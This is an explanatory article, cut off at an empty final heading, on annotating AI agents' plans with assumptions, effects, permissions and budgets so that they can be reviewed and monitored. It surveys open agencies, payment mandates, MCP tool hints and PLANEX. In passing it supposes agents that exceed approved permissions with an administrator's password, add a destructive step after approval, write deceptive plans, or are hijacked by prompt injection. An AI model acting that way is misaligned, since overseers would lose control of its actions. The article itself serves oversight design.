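# Annotating AI plans with assumptions, expected effects and resource budgets

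## What is an annotated plan?

An annotated plan is a set of steps for reaching a goal, with statements about what the steps rely on, what they should change, which rights they need and what resources they will use. The author writes the steps and statements before anyone carries out the first step. Such plans matter for AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that choose actions and perform them with software tools. Developers write an ordinary program's code in advance, so other people can inspect and test it before it runs. An agent composes its course of action while it runs, based on a goal, its observations and the available tools, as Foster argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026). Nobody can examine that course of action beforehand unless the agent first writes it out.

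A planner writes the annotated plan, a reviewer decides whether it may go ahead, and an executor carries it out. Each may be a person or a machine, and one system may fill two of the roles, as when an agent executes the plan it wrote. Eric Drexler's open agency model, however, separates the roles of proposing, selecting and carrying out plans.

### A plan with and without annotations

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to move 12,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent proposes this:

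1. Back up the records.
2. Copy them to the new database.
3. Switch the application over to the new database.

It is a simple database migration, which is a common job. Google Cloud's *Database migration*, a guide for engineers who plan migrations, recommends complex methods for businesses that cannot pause their work, but accepts backing up and restoring the database for businesses that can pause.

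A database administrator who reviews the three lines can see that the order is sensible and that a backup comes first. She cannot tell whether the planner thought about customers who place orders during the copying, whether step 3 touches one setting or fifty, or whether the job will cost four dollars or four hundred. Here is the same plan with annotations:

| Annotation | What the planner declares | Steps |
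|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | There is enough disk space | 1 |
| | The new database is reachable | 2, 3 |
| | Writes to the old database are frozen | 1, 2, 3 |
| Expected effects | All 12,000 records are in the new database | 2 |
| | The old database is unchanged | 1, 2, 3 |
| Permissions | Read the old database | 1, 2 |
| | Write to the new database | 2 |
| | Change one configuration setting | 3 |
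| Budget | 40 dollars, two hours, 3 million tokens | whole plan |

An *assumption* is a claim about the world that the plan relies on but does not bring about. For example, none of the three steps stops customers or other programs from changing the old database, so the planner assumes that someone else has frozen writes to it. Google Cloud includes the freeze in the migration. Engineers stop all changes at the source, wait until the remaining changes have reached the target, and only then switch applications over. If the agent added such a step, the freeze would become an effect of the plan rather than an assumption, and the agent would need a further permission to impose it.

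A *precondition* is a condition that must hold just before a step for the step to work. The freeze is a precondition of the copying, whether or not the plan brings it about. Step 3 also has a precondition, that the records are already in the new database. This is not an assumption, because step 2 is meant to make it true.

An *expected effect* is a change in the world that the planner predicts a step will cause. Software engineers call it a postcondition. Planners can also declare what will stay the same, as in the line about the old database.

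A *permission* is the right to use a tool, read data or change something. The three permissions in the table follow the principle of *least privilege*, under which a program or agent should have only the permissions its task needs. For example, an agent that may only read the old database cannot delete it by mistake.

A *budget* is a declared amount of money, time, tokens or attempts. Tokens are the units of text, often parts of words, that language models read and write, and providers bill by the token. Foster would also let budgets cover risk, meaning the probability of an irreversible error.

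### Claims about the world and requests for authority

Assumptions and expected effects are claims that are true or false regardless of approval. If the disk is too small, it is still too small after the administrator has signed the plan. A permission, such as "write to the new database", is a request for authority, so it is neither true nor false. The agent has that authority only if the administrator grants it. Foster points out that an agent may be able to delete a database without having the authority to do so for its current goal.

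The administrator can also grant only part of a request. OAuth 2.0 is a standard that applications use to get access to people's online accounts. *Checkboxes*, a page from a guide to the standard, explains that a server can grant less access than the application asked for. The administrator could likewise let the agent insert rows into the customer table without giving it access to the rest of the new database. If she doubts a claim, such as that the disk has room, she can't grant part of it, and somebody has to check the disk.

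By asking for a permission, though, the planner implies that the task needs it, and this can be wrong. If the agent had asked for the right to delete records from the old database and then never used it, that would be an *over-request*, which means declaring more permissions than the run uses. The opposite error, *under-declaration*, is declaring less than the run uses.

### Forecasts and caps

The table doesn't show whether the 40 dollars is a *forecast*, meaning the planner's prediction of what the job will cost, or a *cap* on spending authority, meaning the amount at which some mechanism stops the spending.

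Suppose the copying goes slowly and 40 dollars are gone after 9,000 records. If the figure was a forecast, the copying continues and the bill comes to 55 dollars, 15 more than the planner predicted. If it was a cap, the bill stays near 40 dollars and the new database is missing 3,000 customers. The cap limits what the company spends, but it leaves the task unfinished and may not prevent other harm. Foster warns that a limit that acts only once the agent reaches it can take effect after the agent has done something irreversible, and he wants systems that predict consumption and step in earlier. Even in this harmless example, a run that halts between the freeze and the switch leaves the business with a database it cannot write to.

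Some software keeps separate figures for the resources a program needs and the most it may use. In Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a group of machines, users can declare both figures for processing power and memory. Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers* calls the first a "request" and the second a "limit". The scheduler uses the request to pick a machine, and a component on that machine enforces the limit while the program runs.

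A language model's budget can also be a target instead of a cap. The model sees the number and tries to stay within it, which may well change how it works, but the target doesn't stop it from going over. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a setting that gives the company's Claude models a running countdown of the tokens left for a task, so that they can pace their work and finish in an orderly way. Anthropic calls this "a soft hint, not a hard cap". A separate setting cuts off any single response that grows too long.

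Spending can also slightly exceed an enforced limit. In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) set an enforced limit of ten cents on a research session with one of Anthropic's agents. The platform checks spending against the limit between requests to the model and lets a request already under way finish, so the session stopped at twelve cents. It kept its files and conversation, and resumed from the same point once Avilla raised the limit.

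Anyone who sets a budget must also specify what it counts. Avilla's limit covers the model's tokens at list price, so a similar 40-dollar cap would exclude the charge for storing 12,000 records in the new database. The figure of 3 million tokens is also ambiguous, because an agent's software usually resends the whole conversation to the model with every request. Anthropic's task budget counts each piece of the conversation only once. In the company's worked example, the software sends about 20,800 tokens over three requests and the model generates 15,000, but the budget falls by only 19,000. Adding up all the tokens sent and generated would give nearly twice that.

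### Before, during and after the run

Annotations have three uses, and they fall at different times.

*Review* comes before the run. The administrator reads that writes to the old database are frozen, remembers that the web shop takes orders all night, and sends the plan back. The bare plan gave her nothing to object to. She can also ask which configuration setting the agent means to change, and whether the business can spare two hours. The agent may do nothing until she approves. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes an architecture for running agents in which a plan "is not authorization to execute", however detailed it is. Every step declares its inputs, outputs and expected side effects. If someone alters the plan after approval, it may have to pass the policy checks again. Otherwise an agent could get approval for a modest plan and then add a fourth step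 that deletes the old database.

*Monitoring* happens while the plan runs. Before step 1, the executor measures the free disk space. Before step 2, it opens a connection to the new database and confirms that the old one is refusing writes. After step 2, it looks for the records. Throughout, it tracks the money, time and tokens used. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) describes a system in which the surrounding software checks both the action's preconditions and the application's authorization rules before making a call on the agent's behalf. These checks are separate because the agent might be able to reach the new database but have no right to write to it.

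*Audit* comes afterwards, when someone compares the annotations with the trace, the record of the agent's actions and the results it received. The administrator needs a record of the migration that is independent of the plan, so in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), Sharma and Shah have the runtime log what was done separately from what the planner proposed. She can then see which permissions the agent used, what the migration cost, and whether the expected effects came about.

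For that last check, the administrator has to compare the individual records. Google Cloud says a migration should be complete and free of duplicates, among other things, and a count of 12,000 rows doesn't prove either. The new database would show the same total if ten customers were missing and ten others appeared twice.

### How annotations fail

An annotation can be incomplete, inaccurate or unenforced. The example in the table is incomplete. Step 1 produces a backup, but the planner did not request permission to store it. If the agent holds only the three permissions it requested, the run fails at the first step. If it holds more, it will save the file using a permission it never declared, and the administrator will have approved a list that was too short. The example also omits an assumption. The planner considered disk space, but Google Cloud warns that the transaction log, the file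 in which a database records every change, can reach its maximum size and make the migration fail while the disk still has plenty of room. Such omissions are hard to spot because every line in the plan may be correct, so the reviewer has to know enough about databases to notice what is missing.

An *inaccurate* annotation is present in the plan but wrong. Suppose the web shop is indeed closed, but a nightly billing program still writes to the old database and adds thirty charges to customers' records after the agent has copied them. The assumption of frozen writes is then false, and so are both expected effects, because the old database has changed and the new one lacks the thirty charges. The agent switches the application over anyway, and customers see out-of-date accounts. Unlike a missing annotation, an inaccurate one gives the reviewer or executor something to test, and a look at the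 database's recent activity would have exposed this error. A forecast of 40 dollars for a job that costs 70 is also inaccurate, though nobody can confirm that until the bill arrives.

An annotation is *unenforced* when nothing forces the executor to follow it. Suppose the administrator approves the three narrow permissions, but the agent then logs in with her own password, which allows it to do anything to either database. The approved list no longer limits what the agent can do. The same problem affects the labels that providers attach to their tools under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a tool marked as read-only can still delete the user's files. It distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one, and recommends that anyone who needs a guarantee get it from access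 controls or from a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach.

This kind of enforcement works for permissions and caps. The administrator can give the agent a read-only login to the old database, and a meter can cut off spending. But neither can make an assumption true, such as the assumption that writes are frozen. The closest thing to enforcement in that case is a rule requiring the executor to check for the freeze just before it copies and to stop if the check fails.

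## Who has proposed annotated AI plans, and what do current systems declare?

In 2023 Drexler, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued that people should organise capable AI systems as "open agencies". He contrasted this with the single powerful agent common in discussions of AI risk, which has a goal, forms plans that nobody else can see, and acts on them. In an open agency, a person gives a goal as a prompt to generative models, which produce many different plans. Independent critics compare the plans and help select one. Agents built for particular tasks then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, under a schedule and a budget, while separate monitors follow the work and can send the plan back for revision. The person can set the budget in the original prompt, before any plan exists.

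Drexler acknowledges that one large model could fill all of these roles. He thinks the arrangement suits work such as building a factory or developing a drug, which already requires people to coordinate several skills over time. He accepts that a single agent may be efficient and safe for playing a board game or driving a car. In his travel planning example, the AI system proposes options and the only task it performs is making the reservations.

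### Why an open agency's plans would be readable

Drexler expects these plans to be "externalized and interpretable", partly because the model that writes a plan has to hand it to other components, which must be able to interpret it as actions. They could not use a plan that existed only as activations, the numbers inside a neural network while it runs. Drexler also expects critics to reject poorly explained plans. He adds that humans may be able to read the plans too, "with caveats".

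A planner has to give an executor the steps of a plan, but not the assumptions behind them. For example, an executor can copy 12,000 customer records without knowing that the planner assumed a freeze on writes to the old database. The planner is under pressure to state its assumptions only if the critics reject plans that omit them.

One commenter on the essay thought the comparison was unfair to single agents, since developers can also make a single agent write out its plans and work within limits on time and money. The commenter also doubted that a written plan was enough, because someone would have to examine the model's activations from when it wrote the plan to find out whether the plan was deceptive. Finally, the commenter disputed that a system of many parts would be easy to redirect, since corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies have many parts and can be very hard to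 turn from their goals.

Drexler anticipates some of this in the essay. He claims only that separate roles and small steps can make imperfect safety techniques work better and failures less catastrophic, and says people must still watch for dangerous agents. He has no comparable answer to the point about deception, that a model can write a clear plan that misstates its purpose.

Another commenter questioned how much control people gain by choosing among plans. If the models produce about four billion (2³²) plans and the critics pick the best, their choice conveys 32 bits, or 4 bytes, of information about what they want. The plan may be thousands of bytes long, so the choice determines very little of it. The commenter suggested that the critics instead compare two plans at a time and that the planner learn from each comparison. Four billion plans would then allow two billion comparisons, each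 providing up to one bit.

Annotations let people give detailed feedback with less effort. An administrator who writes "the billing program runs at night, so writes are not frozen" tells the planner much more than she would by rejecting the whole plan.

### Proofs that depend on a model of the world

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a more demanding approach, which they called "guaranteed safe AI", with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, or a weaker guarantee such as a limit on the probability of harm, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency built a programme called Safeguarded AI around the idea.

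In an annotated plan's terms, the specification covers the expected effects and the world model contains the assumptions. Suppose a verifier proves that the migration will leave all customer records correct in the new database. If the world model omits the nightly billing program, the proof can be valid and the real migration can still lose thirty charges. With such a proof, the reviewer has to check the world model instead of the plan. This helps if many plans share one world model, because people can then examine it once and carefully, but it helps less if each new task needs its own.

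### Fixing the limits before the agent runs

In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) focus more on authority than on proof. An AI travel agent may find an excellent flight by relying on an outdated company policy, or buy a ticket when it had permission only to suggest one. They call such failures "misclosure", because the answer may be good but the organisation could not approve the action. They propose *intent compilation*, which turns a vague request into documents that people can inspect and that limit what the agent may do.

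They want four of these documents, which they call contracts. Their main example is the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting."

- The *semantic contract* defines the task and what counts as success. The traveller must arrive before the meeting starts and fly in the same cabin class, unless someone approves a change. If the meeting time is missing, the agent must ask.
- The *evidentiary contract* defines which information the agent may rely on. It must use the current travel policy, and flight availability less than 15 minutes old.
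- The *procedural contract* defines the method. The agent retrieves the booking, checks the policy, searches for alternatives and may place a temporary hold on a fare. It also has a way to undo its work, by releasing the hold.
- The *institutional contract* defines the agent's authority. It may act alone on a domestic trip in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than 200, and it must refer anything beyond that to a person.

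Together the four contracts define a *delegation envelope*, the set of actions that the agent may take without asking again. An action is inside the envelope only if it satisfies all four contracts. The agent asks at the boundary, and outside it either refers the matter to a person or does nothing.

Software often cannot tell for certain whether an action satisfies a contract, so Armesto and Kolb also give a version with probabilities. An action *a* is inside the envelope if

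Pr(*a* satisfies all four contracts) ≥ α(R(*a*)),

where R(*a*) is the severity of the action and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. The agent can hold a fare with moderate confidence, for example, but needs more confidence to buy a ticket.

A sequence of actions can be unacceptable even when each action is acceptable on its own. For example, a company may let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but forbid her to do both for the same payment. Besides checking each action, Armesto and Kolb therefore add a condition on the whole sequence, which can cover the order of steps, the accumulated risk and who approved what.

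Unlike an annotated plan, an envelope describes a range of actions and lets the agent choose among them. If the first flight sells out, the agent can book another one inside the envelope without a new review. However, the reviewer is approving flights she has never seen, so she has to anticipate the bad ones. Filling in the contracts also takes work, and Armesto and Kolb warn that too many requirements could make a system unusable or burden its reviewers.

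The proposal has no experimental support so far. Armesto and Kolb predict that, when a task is poorly defined, completing the contracts will help more than giving the model extra time to think. They outline, but have not run, a test in which researchers would spoil one contract at a time, for instance by replacing a current document with an old one, and count unauthorised actions. Both are executives at Taller Technologies, which develops two systems they cite as illustrations, and they say neither is independent evidence.

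### Payment mandates

Online shopping already has something close to a delegation envelope. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for agents that buy things on a person's behalf. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards, is taking over its standardisation. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an agent needs two signed documents: a *checkout mandate*, which covers what it may buy, and a *payment mandate*, which covers how it may pay.

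A user who is present approves the finished shopping cart, but a user who will be away approves a set of limits instead. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of someone who wants two concert tickets near the stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The agent must first restate the request as it has interpreted it. It then drafts the mandates, and a separate program shows them to the user and obtains her signature. That program must not use a language model, so the agent cannot alter what she sees when she approves.

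Two sample mandates in the documentation together permit an agent to buy one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers in women's size 9, from one named shop, for up to 200 dollars. Both expire an hour after they are issued. The agent finds the shoes for 199 dollars, signs a mandate for that exact purchase, and submits it with the user's original mandates. The shop checks that the cart matches the permitted items. The company that supplies the payment credential checks the price, the currency and the payee. Ordinary code must do these checks, even at a company that uses language models for other parts of the sale.

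An earlier version of the AP2 mandate was much looser. In one example, it describes the purchase as "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size" and names no shop or product. A shop's software can enforce the mandate's expiry time but can't reliably test whether shoes are "cool". The current version lets the user list acceptable products by their identifiers, which is easier to check but requires someone to choose the products in advance.

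The limits matter because AP2's designers assume that nobody can yet prevent *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. They therefore require implementers to treat every language model, including the user's own shopping agent, as a potential attacker. A hijacked agent may still choose a bad product, but the mandate limits the loss.

The price limit applies to a single purchase. For repeated purchases, the user can add a total budget, and whoever checks the mandate must then add each new amount to what the agent has already spent. A dishonest agent could try to use a mandate for one pair of shoes to buy two pairs at once. AP2 forbids the agent's software from signing a second purchase until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. The payment companies may reject the duplicate, but the protocol doesn't require them to, so this protection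 depends partly on the software it is meant to restrain. Expiry times are also optional, although AP2 recommends the shortest one that gives the agent enough time to complete the task while the user is absent.

Mandates have no field for assumptions. If the user wants concert tickets because a friend is visiting, and the friend cancels, the agent can still buy the tickets until the mandate expires.

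### Plan modes and tool hints

Coding agents, which write and change software, can take a wider range of actions than a shopping agent. Some, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, have a *plan mode*, in which the agent reads the project's files and proposes a plan, and the user approves it before the agent edits anything. The agent can request permissions along with the plan, such as permission to run the project's tests, so the user can judge each request alongside the work it is for. Assumptions and expected effects appear in the text of the plan only if the agent includes them.

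The Model Context Protocol puts its declarations on tools instead of plans. The provider of a tool can attach four yes-or-no hints, which Model Context Protocol lists:

- whether the tool only reads
- whether its changes can destroy something
- whether it is safe to repeat a call with the same inputs
- whether the tool deals with outside systems or people.

If the provider gives no hints, the client (the program that calls tools for the model) should assume the worst on all four. Many providers leave the hints out, and clients differ in how strictly they apply these assumptions.

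Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification page, requires clients to treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted provider. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, tells clients never to base decisions about using a tool on hints from an untrusted provider. During the original design, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use information it could not trust, and Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore such hints altogether. The designers eventually left each client to decide how much weight to give them.

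As of March 2026, most clients trusted any provider whose software the user had installed. This weakens the rule considerably, because clients then also trust a dishonest provider once the user installs its software. A client that trusts the provider may run a read-only tool without asking, and ask for confirmation before running a destructive one. But at that time no client showed the hints in the confirmation message, where they could have helped the user decide.

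Even an accurate hint can reveal little about a particular step. A tool that runs database commands has the same hints whether the agent uses it to count customer records or delete them. The risk also depends on the agent's other tools. A tool that searches email may be harmless alone, but an attacker could exploit it if the agent can also read web pages and send messages out. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering whether to add annotations that providers would supply while a tool is running.

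The protocol also lets a provider declare the form of a tool's results, and a client can check the results against that declaration. If the provider declares that the migration tool returns a number, the client can reject a reply that contains only text. The client would still accept 12,000 from a tool that had copied 11,000 records, because the check doesn't cover the database.

The table compares the proposals and products. The three products, in the last three rows, have no separate field for assumptions.

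| Proposal or product | Assumptions | Expected effects | Permissions | Budget | Who writes them | What enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open agency model | Not specified | Not specified | Only through limited tasks | Yes | A person sets the goal and can set a budget; models write the plans | Independent monitors, in outline only |
| Guaranteed safe AI | In the world model | In the safety specification | Not separately | Not separately | Developers, possibly with AI help | A verifier checks the effects; nothing makes the world model true |
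| Intent compilation | Partly, as rules about evidence | As conditions for success | Yes | Yes, such as a fare limit | Not settled; people can inspect and approve them | Proposed monitors and access controls, so far untested |
| Plan modes | In the plan's text, if at all | In the plan's text | Yes | No separate field | The agent | The surrounding software can enforce permissions |
| AP2 mandates | No | The purchase | Yes | Price limit and optional total | The agent drafts; the user approves | Shops and payment companies check the limits |
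| Model Context Protocol hints | No | Four yes-or-no hints | No | No | The tool's provider | Nothing in the hints themselves |

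## How can an executor check a plan's assumptions while it runs?

Current products have no separate field for assumptions, but more than fifty years ago robotics researchers built an executor that checked them. It controlled Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. Shakey could move between rooms, take television pictures and push boxes, but *Shakey the Robot*, an account of the project, describes its perception as limited. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, mentions that Shakey's plans could fail because of inaccurate sensor data, mechanical error or actions that did not achieve what the planner intended.

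In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) wanted the robot's executor to skip steps that had become unnecessary, repeat steps that had failed, and ask for a new plan only if the old one could no longer work. They thought making a new plan after every step would be too much work.

### How PLANEX finds its place in a plan

STRIPS, the program that wrote Shakey's plans, describes each action with a precondition, an *add list* of facts the action makes true, and a *delete list* of facts it makes false. To push a box from room 2 into room 1, for example, the robot and the box must both be in room 2, and a door must connect the rooms. The action deletes the old locations of the robot and the box and adds their new location, room 1. STRIPS treats every other fact as unchanged. A statement that only the listed facts change is called a *frame clause*.

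The executor, PLANEX, computes a *kernel* for each point in the plan, which is the set of facts that must be true at that point for the rest of the plan to succeed. PLANEX tests the kernels backward from the goal until it finds one in which every fact is true. If that kernel is the goal, the task is finished. Otherwise, PLANEX carries out the step that follows the kernel and tests the kernels again. If no kernel is true, it calls STRIPS to generate a new plan.

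Suppose the goal of the database migration is that the application uses the new database and that all 12,000 records are in it. The planner must also declare that copying requires a backup, which the original annotations left out. Without that declaration, nothing later in the plan depends on the backup, so an executor that works like PLANEX would skip it and start copying at once.

Fikes and his colleagues stored a plan's facts in a *triangle table*, which shows where each fact comes from and which step relies on it. This is the table for the migration, limited to the facts that a later step or the goal needs:

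| Needed for | True at the start | Added by the backup | Added by the copying | Added by the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | Disk space, writes frozen | | | |
| Copying | New database reachable, writes frozen | Backup exists | | |
| Switch | New database reachable, writes frozen | | Records copied | |
| Goal | | | Records copied | Application uses the new database |

To find the kernel before a step, take that step's row and all the rows below it, but only the columns for what came earlier. The migration has four kernels:

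- Before the backup: disk space, new database reachable, writes frozen.
- Before the copying: backup exists, new database reachable, writes frozen.
- Before the switch: records copied, new database reachable, writes frozen.
- At the goal: records copied, application uses the new database.

Suppose an engineer accidentally empties the new database just after the executor copies the records into it. The kernel before the switch is now false because the records are gone. The kernel before the copying is still true, so the executor goes back one step and copies the records again without repeating the backup.

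If the nightly billing program starts writing to the old database at that point instead, no kernel is true and the executor needs a new plan. All three kernels before the switch require frozen writes, and the application isn't using the new database yet. PLANEX would give STRIPS each kernel as a possible goal, because a short detour is often enough to rejoin the old plan. Here the detour might be a single step that stops the billing program and restores the freeze. The agent has no permission to do that, so the new plan has to go back to the administrator.

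After the detour, the executor has to decide whether the records still count as copied. If it relies on its memory that step 2 succeeded, it will go on to the switch and lose the thirty new charges. If it compares the two databases again, it will notice the difference and repeat the copying. Copying again may create duplicates unless someone empties the new database first, but the plan doesn't list an empty database as a precondition.

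### Working backwards from the goal

PLANEX can compute the same kernels without drawing a table. It starts with the facts that the goal requires and works backwards through the plan. Planning researchers call this *regression*. For step *i*, the rule that Fikes gives amounts to

K(*i*) = P(*i*) ∪ [K(*i* + 1) − A(*i*)],

where K(*i*) is the kernel before the step, P(*i*) is the set of facts that the step's preconditions require, and A(*i*) is the set of facts that the step adds. In other words, the executor needs whatever the step itself requires, plus whatever the rest of the plan requires and the step does not supply. The step must also not delete anything that the rest of the plan requires, but STRIPS rules this out when it builds the plan.

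The kernel before the switch contains three facts, which are that the records are copied, the new database is reachable and writes are frozen. The copying step supplies the copied records and requires a backup, so the kernel before it contains the backup, the reachable database and the frozen writes. The backup step supplies the backup and requires disk space, so the kernel before it contains the disk space, the reachable database and the frozen writes.

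Fikes compares kernels to the assertions that programmers attach to points in a program to prove it correct, an idea that later developed into software contracts. He also states that if a kernel's facts are true in the robot's surroundings and every remaining action has the effects in its description, the rest of the plan will complete the task.

The condition about the robot's surroundings matters because PLANEX has no direct access to them and tests kernels against a stored model of the building. Fikes traces how PLANEX should handle three errors in that model. Shakey has a six-step plan to push three boxes together, starting with box 1. On the way to box 1, it bumps into a box that is missing from the model, so it backs off, takes a picture, adds the box to the model and tries the same step again. It reaches the place where box 1 should be and finds nothing. A second picture shows that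 box 1 is already next to box 2, so PLANEX skips the step of pushing them together. Shakey then drives to the door of the next room and finds it closed. No kernel is true any more, so STRIPS plans a detour through a third room.

The plan required that door to be open, so its first kernel included that condition. PLANEX accepted the condition because the model listed the door as open, and the robot carried out several steps before it discovered the error.

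The 1972 version of PLANEX could also replace the objects in a plan with others of the same kind. If the robot was crossing one room to reach another and found the second door locked, the executor might be able to reuse the same steps to go through a different room. This saves replanning but causes a problem if someone has to approve the plan. If an executor may substitute any database with enough space, it could copy customer records to one that the administrator never considered.

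### Monitoring the reasons for a plan

Kernels show whether a plan can still work, but not whether it is still a good choice. Suppose the planner rejected a faster method, loading the backup file directly into the new database, because the new server had no room for the file. If someone then adds a disk to that server, every kernel stays true and the executor continues with the slower method.

*Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Veloso, Pollack and Cox, 1998) addresses this with a planner that records the facts behind each of its decisions, including facts that led it to set aside an alternative, and monitors them while it continues to plan. In the migration, it would monitor the free space on the new server, even though no step of the chosen plan uses that space. The planner also has less to observe, because it can ignore changes that don't affect those facts.

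To avoid unnecessary replanning, Fritz and McIlraith's *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (2007) annotates a plan with the conditions under which it remains the best one. It computes these conditions by regression from the alternatives the planner compared. Suppose the chosen migration costs 40 dollars and the alternative costs 55, of which 25 is a network fee. The alternative becomes cheaper only if the fee falls below 10 dollars. If the fee falls to 20, the executor can tell from the annotation that the original plan is still the best and continue without replanning.

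Both methods need a planner that records the alternatives it considered, and the second also needs their costs. A language model that writes a plan as ordinary text doesn't automatically produce this record. It can give reasons when asked, but they may not be what determined its choice.

### Checking a tool call in advance

Most agent tools come with an English description and a list of inputs, rather than add and delete lists. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* describes CGAP, a system that builds a planning model from this information. It treats a tool's required inputs as preconditions and its outputs as effects. A language model turns the user's request into goals, and an ordinary search program finds the shortest plan that reaches them.

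For example, suppose a user asks for Monday's weather in Paris and Nice, and Tuesday's weather in Nice. The forecast tool needs coordinates and a date. The planner doesn't have the other tools' results in advance, so it records only whether some coordinates are available, not which city they belong to. Its plan has one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. While the plan runs, the language model detects that the plan also needs lookups for Nice and for Tuesday's date. The surrounding software accepts such additions only if the rest of the plan remains valid.

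Besides checking preconditions before each tool call, the software requires every input to come from an identifiable source, such as the user's message or an earlier result. This prevents the model from inventing a latitude, but the model can still use the latitude of Paris for a forecast in Nice, because both cities' coordinates satisfy the same precondition. A language model checks for such mistakes after the call. That is early enough for a weather forecast, but not for a tool that cancels orders, because the check can't undo a wrong cancellation.

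CGAP beat an ordinary tool-calling agent in all 15 comparisons, which covered three small language models from 2025 and four benchmarks. The margin ranged from 5.1 to 28.9 percentage points. The strongest of the three models, GPT-5 mini, gained the least.

The most informative results for precondition checking come from ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which some tools work only when a device has the right settings. For example, sending a message requires cellular service, and turning that on may require turning off low-battery mode first. On these tasks, an ordinary agent based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 62.8 out of 100, and 79.6 when the researchers put the rules about settings in its prompt. CGAP, whose software used the same rules to plan and to check each call, scored 98.4. Putting the rules in the prompt therefore achieved about half of CGAP's improvement over the ordinary agent.

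This is good evidence for enforcing preconditions outside the model, though it comes from one model and one benchmark, and the researchers wrote the rules by hand. It also doesn't show how much the precondition check contributed on its own, because none of the ablations (tests with one part of the system changed or removed) removed only that check. They replaced the planner, dropped the requirement to cite sources, or dropped the check after the call.

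One of these tests shows how often a model's own plan breaks its preconditions. A language model wrote the plans instead of the search program, and the software checked them and allowed one correction. Even so, 23% of turns ended with an invalid plan for gpt-oss-20b, 19% for Qwen3-32B and 4% for GPT-5 mini, so this kind of check may find fewer errors with better models. In the tasks about device settings, many plans passed the check but contained extra or badly ordered steps.

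### Asking a model to judge each step

When a condition is too vague for a program to test, developers often ask a language model whether a step has gone well.

The RunAgent system (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) carries out plans written in English. Before execution starts, a language model reads the task and lists the constraints that a correct solution must satisfy, including any that the task only implies. Each constraint must contain a single requirement, which makes it easier to check. After each step, the system selects the constraints relevant to that step and tests them one at a time.

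Each test takes two calls to the model. In the first, the model explains whether the result violates the constraint, and in the second, it reads the explanation and gives a verdict. Srivastava and colleagues separated the two because a single call sometimes reported a violation while giving reasons why there was none. They also show the checking model only a short summary of the work so far, since a model that sees the whole task may start solving it instead of checking the result.

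On a set of 1,000 calendar-scheduling problems, RunAgent gave the expected answer 75.4% of the time without constraint checking and 81.1% with it. These figures understate its accuracy because some problems have several solutions. The researchers inspected 188 answers that didn't match the expected ones and found that 51 were correct, which raises the accuracy with checking to 86.2%.

If a step keeps failing, RunAgent retries it a limited number of times, then asks a language model for an answer and accepts it without further checks. This lets the plan finish, which is reasonable for a scheduling puzzle. In the migration, the same rule would let the agent switch to the new database after several failed checks. An executor that handles anything valuable should instead stop and ask a person when its retries run out.

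The calendar problems also don't test the hardest part of checking assumptions, because the problem text contains everything relevant and nothing changes while the system works. In the migration example, a model could infer from the request that every customer must appear exactly once in the new database, but it would have to be told, or look for itself, to learn that a billing program runs at night.

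Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, studied 104 tasks on live websites, a less controlled setting. Their agent divides a task into subgoals, such as choosing a particular amusement park on a company's site. After the agent works on a subgoal, a language model uses a text version of the page and the list of actions to judge whether the subgoal has been reached. If repeated attempts fail, the agent makes a new plan. PLANEX calculates where to resume, but this agent asks the model whether to continue from the last successful subgoal or start again.

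To test the judge, the researchers checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 41, or 82%. With such a small sample, the true rate could be between about 69% and 90%. Errors add up over a plan. People wrote an average of about three subgoals per plan for these tasks. If the judge is right 82% of the time and its errors are independent, it will judge all three correctly in only about 55% of plans.

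Even with subgoals written by people, the best of the three models tested completed every subgoal in only 38.5% of plans. About a third of its actions had no effect on the page, and 32% of its attempts to open a web address directly led to pages that did not exist. A simple program can detect many of these failures by comparing the page before and after an action, so a developer could use the language model only for questions that need interpretation. Detecting failures also lets the agent replan. One round of replanning substantially improved the best model's results but did little for Google's gemini-flash-2.5, the weakest of the three.

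### Facts the executor cannot observe

An executor can measure free disk space directly, but it can't directly observe that writes are frozen. It can read the setting that blocks writes, but the billing program may use an administrator's account that ignores the setting. It can try to write to the old database, but that requires a permission it doesn't have and would alter the database if the freeze had failed. Both tests check only the present, while the plan assumes that nobody will write for the next two hours.

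Planners can sometimes replace an assumption about what other programs will do with one about what they did, which is easier to observe. For example, the executor can note the last entry in the old database's transaction log before copying and look again afterwards. If there is no new entry, the database did not change in between.

A planner can also make observation part of the plan. In ToolSandbox, CGAP can't send a message until it has looked up whether cellular service is on, so the search program adds a lookup step. Shakey's planner had no such rule for doors. With one, the robot could have looked at the door before moving any boxes, although it would have had to drive there first.

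### Costs and false alarms

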